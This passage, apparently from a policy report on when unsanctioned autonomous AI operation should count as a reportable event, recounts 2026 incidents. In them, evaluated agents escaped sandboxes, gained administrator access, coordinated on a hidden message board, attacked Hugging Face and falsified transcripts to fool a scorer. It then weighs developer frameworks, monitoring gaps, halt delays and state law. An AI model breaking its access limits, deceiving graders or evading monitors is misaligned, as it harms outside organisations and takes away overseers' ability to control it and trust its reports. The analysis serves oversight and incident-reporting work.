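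Early detection still matters outside the datacenter, and for a short period it may matter more there than anywhere else. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", in which a highly capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet set up backup infrastructure or spread widely. It still depends on computers and networks that people can identify, so finding it then could mean calling one cloud company instead of facing an international emergency. But Gruetzemacher also notes that detection is much harder outside a development environment, so people are likely to miss the window.

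Somani and colleagues also conclude that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Even if a case were discovered promptly, people could argue for days about whether it was serious enough to trigger one.

The RAND exercise by Smith and colleagues shows what "detected but not stoppable" might look like. In its scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The damage is obvious at once, but participants learn only a week later that rogue AI agents caused it. Until then, they have to choose between conflicting responses. If China launched the attack, they might prepare for war, but if a rogue AI did, they would need China's help to lock down networks. Many participants thought an effective response to such widespread agents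 might be nearly impossible. RAND wrote the scenario so that the agents had already spread, so the exercise provides little evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that people can notice damage without detecting its cause.

For the most extreme cases, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the resulting pulses damage electronics on the ground. By a rough estimate, covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. The second is to shut down the internet, but it has too many redundant connections for this to work fully. The third is to release specialized AI tools to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing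 power, but these tools are speculative and might themselves escape control. Vermeer concludes that existing measures are unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that preventing the situation is most important.

These responses are for the worst case, an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to datacenters. But a weak agent on one rented server is also an external case, and the cloud company can probably stop it by closing the account.

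Closing the account an agent was using stops the copy that used it, but the agent may have already put its weights somewhere else. The developer should therefore not record the case as "detected and stopped" until investigators have good evidence that no other copy remains.

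## What the incidents of 2026 show about the endpoint

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provide real cases for testing the endpoint. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems after weeks of warning signs. In September, a single agent briefly reached the internet without permission, apparently without doing any damage.

### From a note in May to an attack in July

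The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

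The activity had begun two months earlier, during training. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody had allowed agents to communicate this way |
| May 26 | Some reached the internet without authorization | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
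| June 26–27 | They gained administrator control of an internal software service | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Their heavy activity made the service fail | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| July 8–10 | They reached the internet again, set up a new message board and broke into an outside application | Evaluations continued |
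| July 11–13 | They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI didn't know |
| July 16 | Some were now targeting OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19–20 | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | After another alert, OpenAI stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The break-in at Hugging Face came 46 days after the first unauthorized internet access. Agents had broken into the outside application, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, two days earlier, on July 9. As far as the technical report shows, agents repeatedly broke OpenAI's limits for about six weeks before they broke into another company's systems.

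Some harm did occur during those weeks. On May 26, agents in an unrelated experiment found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Some of these incidents may have happened during the same six weeks. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity involving its agents, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*.

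This is good evidence for an early endpoint. People inside OpenAI had seen the forbidden internet access in May, but an assessor who waited for outside harm might still have been revising the date of the first harm in the autumn.

### What OpenAI would have had to do

In late May, two of the three conditions clearly held. The agents had no permission to reach the internet, and no person was directing them to do it. The third condition, persistence, was doubtful. The internal team had seen one agent using the message board and some instances of internet access, which an assessor could reasonably have dismissed as short episodes in runs that would soon end. An endpoint with a minimum duration of several days might not have required any action.

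A filter based on access would have worked better, because it counts any unauthorized run that can reach the internet. The team would then have had to report what it saw to the people in charge of security, who could have searched for other agents doing the same. That report would have mattered because even in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the communication was.

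By June 27 the case was much stronger. The agents had controlled an internal service since the previous day, and one had created a lasting user account on it. Responders traced the alert to the evaluation and worked out that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff still let the run continue.

The staff's decision to let the run continue is easier to understand because agents instructed to hack will set off hacking alarms, and the staff had no sign that anyone outside had been harmed. If the endpoint had been outside harm, continuing would have looked reasonable. Under the proposed endpoint, the staff would have had to ask whether agents were operating persistently outside their limits, and the user account was strong evidence that they were. OpenAI would then have had two weeks to act before the agents reached Hugging Face.

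Stopping the run might not have been enough, though. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI did much of what an early endpoint would require. It shut down the compromised service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the vendor. The agents regained internet access a day after evaluations resumed. Many of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the unauthorized internet access were available. OpenAI later found that severe forms of unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model.

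If the model had learned the behavior in training, cleaning the computers couldn't have removed it. Under an endpoint defined by what is running, the operation would count as over on July 5 and a new one would count as starting on July 8, although both probably had the same cause. To prevent the second, a rule would also have needed conditions for restarting, such as explaining why the agents had behaved this way and testing whether they would do it again.

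OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitor it ran in its investigation. A day's warning would still have been valuable, but the June alert, which people saw, came two weeks before the breach.

### Permitted computers, forbidden access

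OpenAI launched these agents on its own computers for a test it had approved. The agents ran commands on other companies' servers, but there is no public evidence that they copied the model's weights there. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. If the agents had set up an independent copy of the model elsewhere, the attack could have continued.

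Whether this was a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense depends on which safety measures he would count. OpenAI had deliberately left out the safeguards it uses for its public products in order to measure the models' full abilities. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning didn't cover the evaluation either. At the start, the agents were running in the system OpenAI had designed, so by Shlegeris's architecture test this was not a rogue deployment. Anthropic's looser test of "reduced safeguards" doesn't help much here, because OpenAI itself had reduced them.

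The case for calling this an internal rogue deployment gets stronger as the agents bypass the remaining measures. They had defeated the network isolation by July 8, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to a cluster that supported OpenAI's research environment. The administrator access is stronger evidence than the network breach, because administrators can change what a system runs and who can see it. But it doesn't prove that the agents started unmonitored copies of a model.

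Under the three conditions, it is clearer that the agents acted without authorization. An agent's permission to run includes limits on its access, and these agents exceeded them. Another agent's approval doesn't remove those limits. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the message board. The first agent treated the message as authorization, although nobody at OpenAI had given any.

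Persistence is harder to judge. The rule for linked runs treats them as one operation if the first launches the next, but OpenAI launched these runs, and the link between them was what earlier agents left behind. On July 19, for example, agents using a different model regained administrator access with material from earlier agents' activity. The rule should therefore also cover runs that inherit unauthorized access from earlier ones. With that change, the July runs count as one operation lasting from July 8 to about July 20, which clearly meets the endpoint.

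### Who detected what

The June 27 alert doesn't fit any of the five detection states, because people found the activity and could have stopped it but let it continue. A register needs a separate entry for this, "detected and left running", and a company should get no credit for it. Letting the activity continue is arguably a worse failure than missing it, because the monitoring had worked.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each saw only part of the July attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems but didn't know which model powered the attacker's agents, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI had the agents but didn't know about the attack. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies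 made the connection three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Gomez and colleagues give a similar split in visibility as a reason to act before anyone confirms harm.

Time to detection is also ambiguous. It was about 12 days if measured from July 8 to July 20, when OpenAI understood what had happened, and 55 days if measured from the first unauthorized internet access on May 26. It was a few days at most if the internal team that noticed something in late May was able to act. A company that publishes only one of these figures should state which start and end dates it used.

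The agents also made some effort to hide what they were doing. They researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained their answers, but human investigators rely on the same transcripts. An assessor should therefore raise the grade for potential harm, even without evidence that the agents meant to deceive people. Some agents refused to join the attack. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that a few briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

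METR's investigation covered events only up to July 13, six days before agents gained administrator access to the research cluster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, noted that the public evidence can't rule out a persistent rogue deployment inside OpenAI, or even self-exfiltration, after that date, though he doubted that either had happened. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew about and began rebuilding the cluster, which makes a surviving copy less likely. "Detected and stopped" is the best entry for July, but it depends on OpenAI's own account of the last week.

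### A brief escape and an 11-day pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet. Kahn reports that it found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the access as limited and attributes it to a configuration error.

Kahn doesn't say when anyone flagged the access or stopped the run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from September 20 to October 1. If the pause began on the day of the incident, OpenAI probably noticed the access and stopped the run within hours. OpenAI didn't announce that work had resumed until October 23, the day KSL published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security,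 no internet access*.

Kahn reports no damage from the chatbot queries but leaves open whether the episode involved anything more. The research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. If so, OpenAI may have caught the less serious of two cases.

Taken alone, the chatbot case falls short of the endpoint because it was unsanctioned and autonomous but not persistent. Wallstreetcn describes the access as brief, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent could restart itself. Still, OpenAI detected and stopped the activity, and it also stopped all use of its most capable models. This was a far stronger response than in June, when the evaluation continued after agents had controlled an internal service for a day.

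The September response makes sense as a judgment about whether OpenAI's controls could prevent harm. OpenAI had announced stronger controls in August, and a month later an agent found a gap in its network restrictions. The gap mattered more than the queries because a more dangerous agent could have used it. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. The July response lacked this kind of restart condition.

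An assessor who recorded only persistent operation would have missed this useful warning. But if every brief escape required the same pause, three escapes a month would keep training stopped permanently. A more sensible rule would require an immediate report and an end to the affected run, with the decision on a wider pause depending on what the escape revealed.

### Limited damage, lost control or growing pains

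The July incident could seem fairly mild if judged by its damage. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and notes that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The cost was probably far below Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control.

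Others judged the incident by what the agents had done without human direction. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it a turning point. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes it as the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would have been a serious felony if a human had done it. The incident probably wouldn't count as loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, because OpenAI regained control within days of understanding the problem, though at considerable expense.

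Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, was more concerned about later models. He asked in Booth's article what people should expect from much more powerful models if one of this capability couldn't be contained. He called the incident a wake-up call about loss of control and the security of AI companies. His concern applies regardless of how much damage Hugging Face suffered. It depends on whether containment improves more slowly than the models do, and the September escape is some evidence that it might.

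John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, took the calmest view. *AI models’ breakout from human control sparks ‘told-you-so’ moment* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) places him among experts who see the attack as a sign of what it calls AI's "growing pains". He pointed out that people have launched cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that help models attack also help them defend. He also noted that stories about dangerous models benefit OpenAI because investors take them as a sign that the models are powerful.

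Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew OpenAI was involved, so the attack wasn't a marketing story, though Thickstun is right that OpenAI had an incentive to make its models sound powerful. His point about defense is a reason not to panic about hacking ability in general. It doesn't address why agents could ignore their limits for weeks, a problem that better defenses at Hugging Face wouldn't have fixed.

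Hobbhahn and Thickstun spoke in July, before the detailed reports appeared in August. Several experts told Booth that the lack of detail made the incident's severity hard to judge. OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. An early label of "catastrophe" or "growing pains" would have relied on an incomplete and partly mistaken account, which is another reason to report incidents immediately and assess their severity later.

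Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on Substack that July's events felt "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI, Platformer reports. She was describing how far agents' behavior had moved toward what a takeover would involve, in its scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not estimating the probability of one. She had in mind a takeover that would begin inside the AI company.

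Cotra had studied the transcripts closely, so her description of the agents deserves weight. The percentage is harder to use, because nobody knows how much distance remains or whether the next step is as easy as the last. An assessor can't multiply it by a number of deaths to get an expected harm. Her separate forecast is more useful for this endpoint. She thought frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months, which suggests she regarded the events of July as a step toward such a deployment rather than an example of one.

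The incident may have seemed less exceptional inside OpenAI. An employee told Booth anonymously that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch the holes. This familiarity might help explain why staff could see agents breaking their limits in June and still let the run continue. OpenAI was also slow to disclose an earlier case in which its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. The company explained, as quoted by TechRadar, that neither it nor the wider AI community yet had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment".

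## How developers' safety frameworks treat it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangers it watches for and what it will do as a model approaches them. It is the natural place for the reporting standard that OpenAI said the field lacked. A framework could treat unsanctioned operation as an outcome the developer promises to prevent, a step toward some other harm, a capability that calls for extra safeguards, or an incident that staff have to respond to.

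The role a framework gives unsanctioned operation affects what must happen after the engineer finds the hidden copy on day 10. If the framework covers only capabilities, the company has learned something about its model, but nobody has to stop anything. OpenAI has changed the role it gives unsanctioned operation several times since 2023.

### A reason to stop development in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded four kinds of risk from low to critical, including "model autonomy". A model's autonomy risk was critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction, copy itself past the security then in place, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI justified the first two criteria by the loss of control such a model would bring, without mentioning damage. It wrote that controlling the model "would be very difficult" and that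 the model might adapt to people's attempts to shut it down.

OpenAI promised to develop a model further only if its risk, after safety measures, was rated high or lower. If a model could still survive and replicate by itself, OpenAI would have had to stop developing it, even if nobody had forecast any deaths. OpenAI described its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. This is close to the reasoning for an early endpoint.

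This was still a capability threshold. A model could cross it in a test without ever running unauthorized, and a weak model that ran unauthorized for months might never cross it. The self-exfiltration part also depended on the company's security. If a model could get past the current controls, OpenAI could bring it back below the threshold by improving them. That is sensible for weights that might leave the company's systems, but the copy on day 1 never has to get past the outer defenses, so finding it would not have shown that the model was critical.

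### A subject for research in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split model autonomy into separate categories. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" became a research category, which OpenAI would study without setting a threshold. OpenAI said the threat models for it were "not yet sufficiently mature" and that it might become a tracked category later.

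OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. There must be an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, and the capability must be measurable with tests. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also have been impossible to cause with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must either be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

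The copy on day 1 does badly on the last criterion because nobody feels any harm and an engineer can easily end the run. A copy that had spread to computers in many countries might be impossible to remedy, but it would still fail the severity criterion unless someone could explain how it would lead to thousands of deaths.

OpenAI also narrowed its definition of replication. In 2023, a model met the definition if it could survive and replicate. By 2025, it also had to be able to "commit illegal activities that collectively constitute causing severe harm", so independence alone was no longer enough.

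The new definition also excluded any model that relied on capabilities tracked in other categories. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers, as in the experiments by Air and colleagues, would come under cybersecurity. That left agents that survive by other means, such as earning money and renting servers as an ordinary customer. The hypothetical copy has reached that stage by day 20, but to meet the definition it would also have to be capable of severe harm without hacking.

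There is a decent case for the change. A threshold can halt development, so OpenAI would struggle to defend one if it couldn't explain how crossing it leads to harm. It also deliberately set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. But an immature threat model is a strange reason to be less cautious. If nobody can work out what a system would do after it starts running by itself, preventing it from starting may be the only useful safeguard a developer has.

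OpenAI kept part of the older concern under cybersecurity. It warned that a model good at both hacking and long independent tasks might bypass sandboxes or monitoring, which could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". This is nearly the same as Shlegeris's idea of an instrumental catastrophe. Fifteen months after the warning, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes.

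Along with this warning, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The agents in July 2026 were taking a test on research computers, and it isn't obvious that a test counts as deployment. So the requirement may not have applied to them, even though OpenAI had foreseen this kind of event.

### Loss of control returns in 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for OpenAI's own approach. The new framework lists loss of control as one of four risk categories. This category covers risks from the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", including a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". It also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder,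 assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Evading the developer's controls is enough under this wording, so the hidden copy and the July agents would probably both fit. But OpenAI is defining a category of risk here, and it measures severe harm by results, so evading control is still a route to severe harm rather than a severe harm in itself. Its example of severe harm is a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in losses. The financial figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the 2025 framework, and close to the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues start to use the term "loss of control".

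OpenAI then grades models on three tiers, based on their autonomy, their ability to deceive and their "potential to take unsanctioned or unauthorized action".

| Tier | What the model can do alone | How well it can evade people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complex tasks with many steps, but not at the level of an expert | It deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Complex, sustained tasks, about as well as a human expert | It can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests, and can evade monitoring of its written reasoning |
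| 3 | Most complex projects, better than the best experts and for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

The tiers describe what a model could do, so a model can reach tier 3 without ever having run outside its authorization. OpenAI says the tiers are exploratory and may change substantially, except for the parts about self-improvement.

OpenAI's governance framework doesn't address several points that the endpoint depends on. It sets no minimum duration for a run that evades control and has no separate rule for a model that operates without permission. It refers to an incident response plan with its own definitions but doesn't reproduce them, so a reader can't tell whether the copy on day 1 would be an incident.

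In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the concerns were theoretical. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version on September 1, and its *Path to Astra* used that version to classify Astra as the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capabilities. At that level, the 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework still had no threshold for replication.

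### Safety cases and the 35-second halt

OpenAI made the changes most relevant to this endpoint in separate documents that autumn. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 while training of its most capable models was paused after an agent reached the internet, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

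OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Investigations matter because a safety case written in early July that left out the June alert could have described the sandbox accurately and still been badly wrong about whether it would contain the model.

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the stages differ. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

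During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Research models haven't finished their safety training, and they take vast numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. They may also work in very large groups, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

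Once OpenAI employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, and from then on it relies more on alignment and on automated checks of the model's actions. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, including whether it tries to get around security limits. OpenAI also watches closely for attempts to send confidential data out. After public release, it adds investigations of users and accounts.

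Separate rules for research close the gap that the 2025 framework may have left, but OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Two of OpenAI's November rules treat some unsanctioned operation as an incident before any harm occurs. If monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts the security team and stops the job. If any safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates whether or not harm resulted, and discloses the failure if it can and thinks it appropriate. Neither rule requires the operation to persist, so even a connection lasting seconds would be enough.

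The automatic stop covers much less than the rule about failed safeguards. An agent that started a hidden copy without touching the internet wouldn't necessarily trigger the stop, although OpenAI would have to investigate once someone found the copy. OpenAI also chooses whether to disclose an incident. Any employee can propose disclosure, and the company looks for cases itself. If people disagree, its internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

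OpenAI built *Control Room*, a central system connected to every research job that runs a model. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if Control Room fails. The halt happens in shared infrastructure, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to computers briefly caching the result of a check on whether a job may run. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

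That check could also help with a problem of definition. If a job can run only while a central system permits it, an investigator can look up whether it was authorized instead of piecing the answer together from policies and emails. But a halt stops only jobs that check for permission, so it presumably wouldn't stop a copy running on its own software, on chips outside the system.

The September case suggests that the automatic stop may matter more than the 35 seconds. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The job then continued for about two and a half hours. Nearly all of the delay came after the alert. For the cases it covers, an automatic stop removes the wait for a person to decide to end the run, which a faster switch would not shorten.

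If 10,000 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect. A halt also cannot undo what they have already done on another company's computers.

### What Anthropic has to argue

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, makes published arguments about risk central. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February, adding public safety goals and Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Before then, the policy already required an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them.

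The rewritten policy has a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic commits at that point to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring in detail, whatever its competitors do. At the threshold for automated research, it commits to pursue the goals on its public roadmap, which it calls "ambitious but achievable". By GovAI's account, neither threshold triggers an automatic halt.

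A developer in this position has to show that its models are unlikely to cause a disaster by acting on goals of their own. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists claims that could support this conclusion. The developer could argue that the model can't carry out the harm by itself, has good values, or reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out. It could also argue that oversight would catch the model, or that the surrounding system gives it no "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm".

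Of these claims, the one based on weak capabilities may be the easiest to support with tests, but it weakens as models improve. Claims based on values or obedience have to hold in situations that nobody has tested. A year without detected incidents is not enough to support a claim based on oversight, because the monitors may have missed some. The claim about persistence is the most relevant to the hidden copy, and an engineer can check much of it by looking at an agent's permissions.

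Anthropic's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows why each pathway to harm needs its own argument. The report's point that an escaped model might run out of money, for example, does not apply to a rogue deployment inside the company, which would use the company's own chips without paying for them. Because the unsanctioned run is one step toward harm in both pathways, Anthropic can also address the risk by showing that later steps would fail.

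The company holds most of the evidence for such arguments, so outsiders need a way to check it. Version 3.4 has sections on choosing external reviewers, their access and redactions. Outside review matters more because the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic argued, according to Axios, that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might require such a pause. This may be true, and a Risk Report is meant to provide the support for such a claim.

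### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a Chinese framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is organized around levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks. In September 2025, the company extended the framework to cover models that might interfere with operators' ability "to direct, modify or shut down their operations" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under that version, the company looked for the point at which a model reasons well enough about means and ends to have "the potential to undermine human control". It used most of the capability levels to help define which risks it would accept, but excluded the misalignment levels because they were "exploratory and intended for illustration only".

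Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework combined misalignment and the automation of AI research into a single risk domain. Combining them makes sense for addressing internal rogue deployment, since an agent that does AI research is likely to need the access that would let it start a copy of itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, describes it as an improvement overall, but criticizes the new governance section as thin and the company's continued reliance on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

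Google DeepMind's separate plan for protecting itself from its own AI, which Fortune reported on, is much closer to the proposed endpoint because it classifies events, such as a hidden internal deployment. An assessor who read only the framework would look for a dangerous ability instead.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names loss of control as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta says the loss of control section is new in this version. The framework's stated concern is capabilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes". On that wording, a run that harmed nobody would matter mainly as evidence of what the model could do later.

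xAI (2026) is more explicit about the order of events. In its framework of June 30, loss of control is a risk domain next to others such as offensive cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI describes these domains as "principal pathways through which severe or systemic harm may arise". The harm itself falls on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An AI system that escaped control would be on a pathway, and the assessor would still have to follow it to the end.

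The Chinese framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI touches on unsanctioned autonomous operation through testing. The technical report applying the framework includes a self-replication test, which measures what a model tends to do under pressure before anyone has to respond to a real case.

| Framework | Main role of unsanctioned operation | Deciding words or rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Capability threshold that could stop development | "survive and replicate in the wild" |
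| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability to research, with no threshold | "not yet sufficiently mature" |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Part of a risk category, graded by capability | "evading the controls of a model developer or user" |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Incident that triggers a response | Failed safeguards are investigated with or without harm |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pathway to harm that the company must argue is unlikely | Risk Reports that "quantify risk" |
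| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Capability threshold | "the potential to undermine human control" |
| Meta, version 2 | Part of a catastrophic risk area | "severe, large-scale outcomes" |
| xAI, June 2026 | Step toward another harm | "principal pathways" |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Behavior to test for | Self-replication under threat of termination |

None of the wording in the table treats unsanctioned autonomous operation as a catastrophe in itself, as the strongest version of the proposal would. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when a model's ability to run independently was enough to halt development, and again in November 2026, when a failed safeguard became enough to start an investigation. The 2023 rule applied before a model had done anything, even if the evidence that it ever would was weak. The 2026 rule is easier to apply because it requires an actual failure, but it is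 useless until someone notices that failure.

### Whether detection changes the response

Capability thresholds don't depend on detecting an escape. OpenAI designated Astra critical because of what the model could do with the right tools and access, and that designation requires safeguards even if no copy of Astra has ever escaped.

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI responds to "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected" by verifying the information and reviewing the safeguards. The governance framework has a longer procedure, which begins when OpenAI learns of a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it qualifies as an incident and how severe it is, contain it if necessary, and look for the root cause. If a serious incident undermines the reasons for accepting the risks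 of a model covered by EU law, OpenAI may also have to update its published safety report on that model.

Under the November rules, detecting that a research model has reached the internet triggers an automatic halt, the strongest immediate response. This doesn't mean that OpenAI considers detected cases worse, since a company can only halt what it knows about. The governance framework doesn't give a lower grade to a case that staff caught early, although the separate incident plan may do so when it sets severity.

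The ability to avoid detection changes how OpenAI grades a model. Reliable evasion is part of tier 2, and at tier 3, monitoring can no longer rule evasion out. A model can therefore get a stricter grade for being able to hide before it has hidden anything. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had. This is a reasonable way to account for undetected cases, which an incident register can't include.

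It doesn't account for an agent that is merely unwatched, which might belong to tier 1. For such agents, OpenAI relies on broad monitoring, which according to 日本時事新聞 now covers everything its frontier models produce in research and internal use.

When OpenAI finds a case, its governance framework requires staff to determine whether the company must legally report it. Whether it must report a model copy that ran for ten days and harmed nobody depends on how the law defines an incident.

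## How legislation treats operation outside control

In California, a developer that found the ten-day copy would usually not have to report it. SB 53, the state's main law on advanced AI, requires developers to report a loss of control only once it has injured someone, although a separate rule covers models that deceive their developers. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of a reportable loss of control, but New York's legislature first passed a much broader one.

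### What California developers must report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including unreleased ones.

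*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines two terms that are easy to confuse. "Catastrophic risk" determines what a developer must assess and plan for, and "critical safety incident" determines what it must report.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to enormous harm in a single incident. The incident must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things:

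- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
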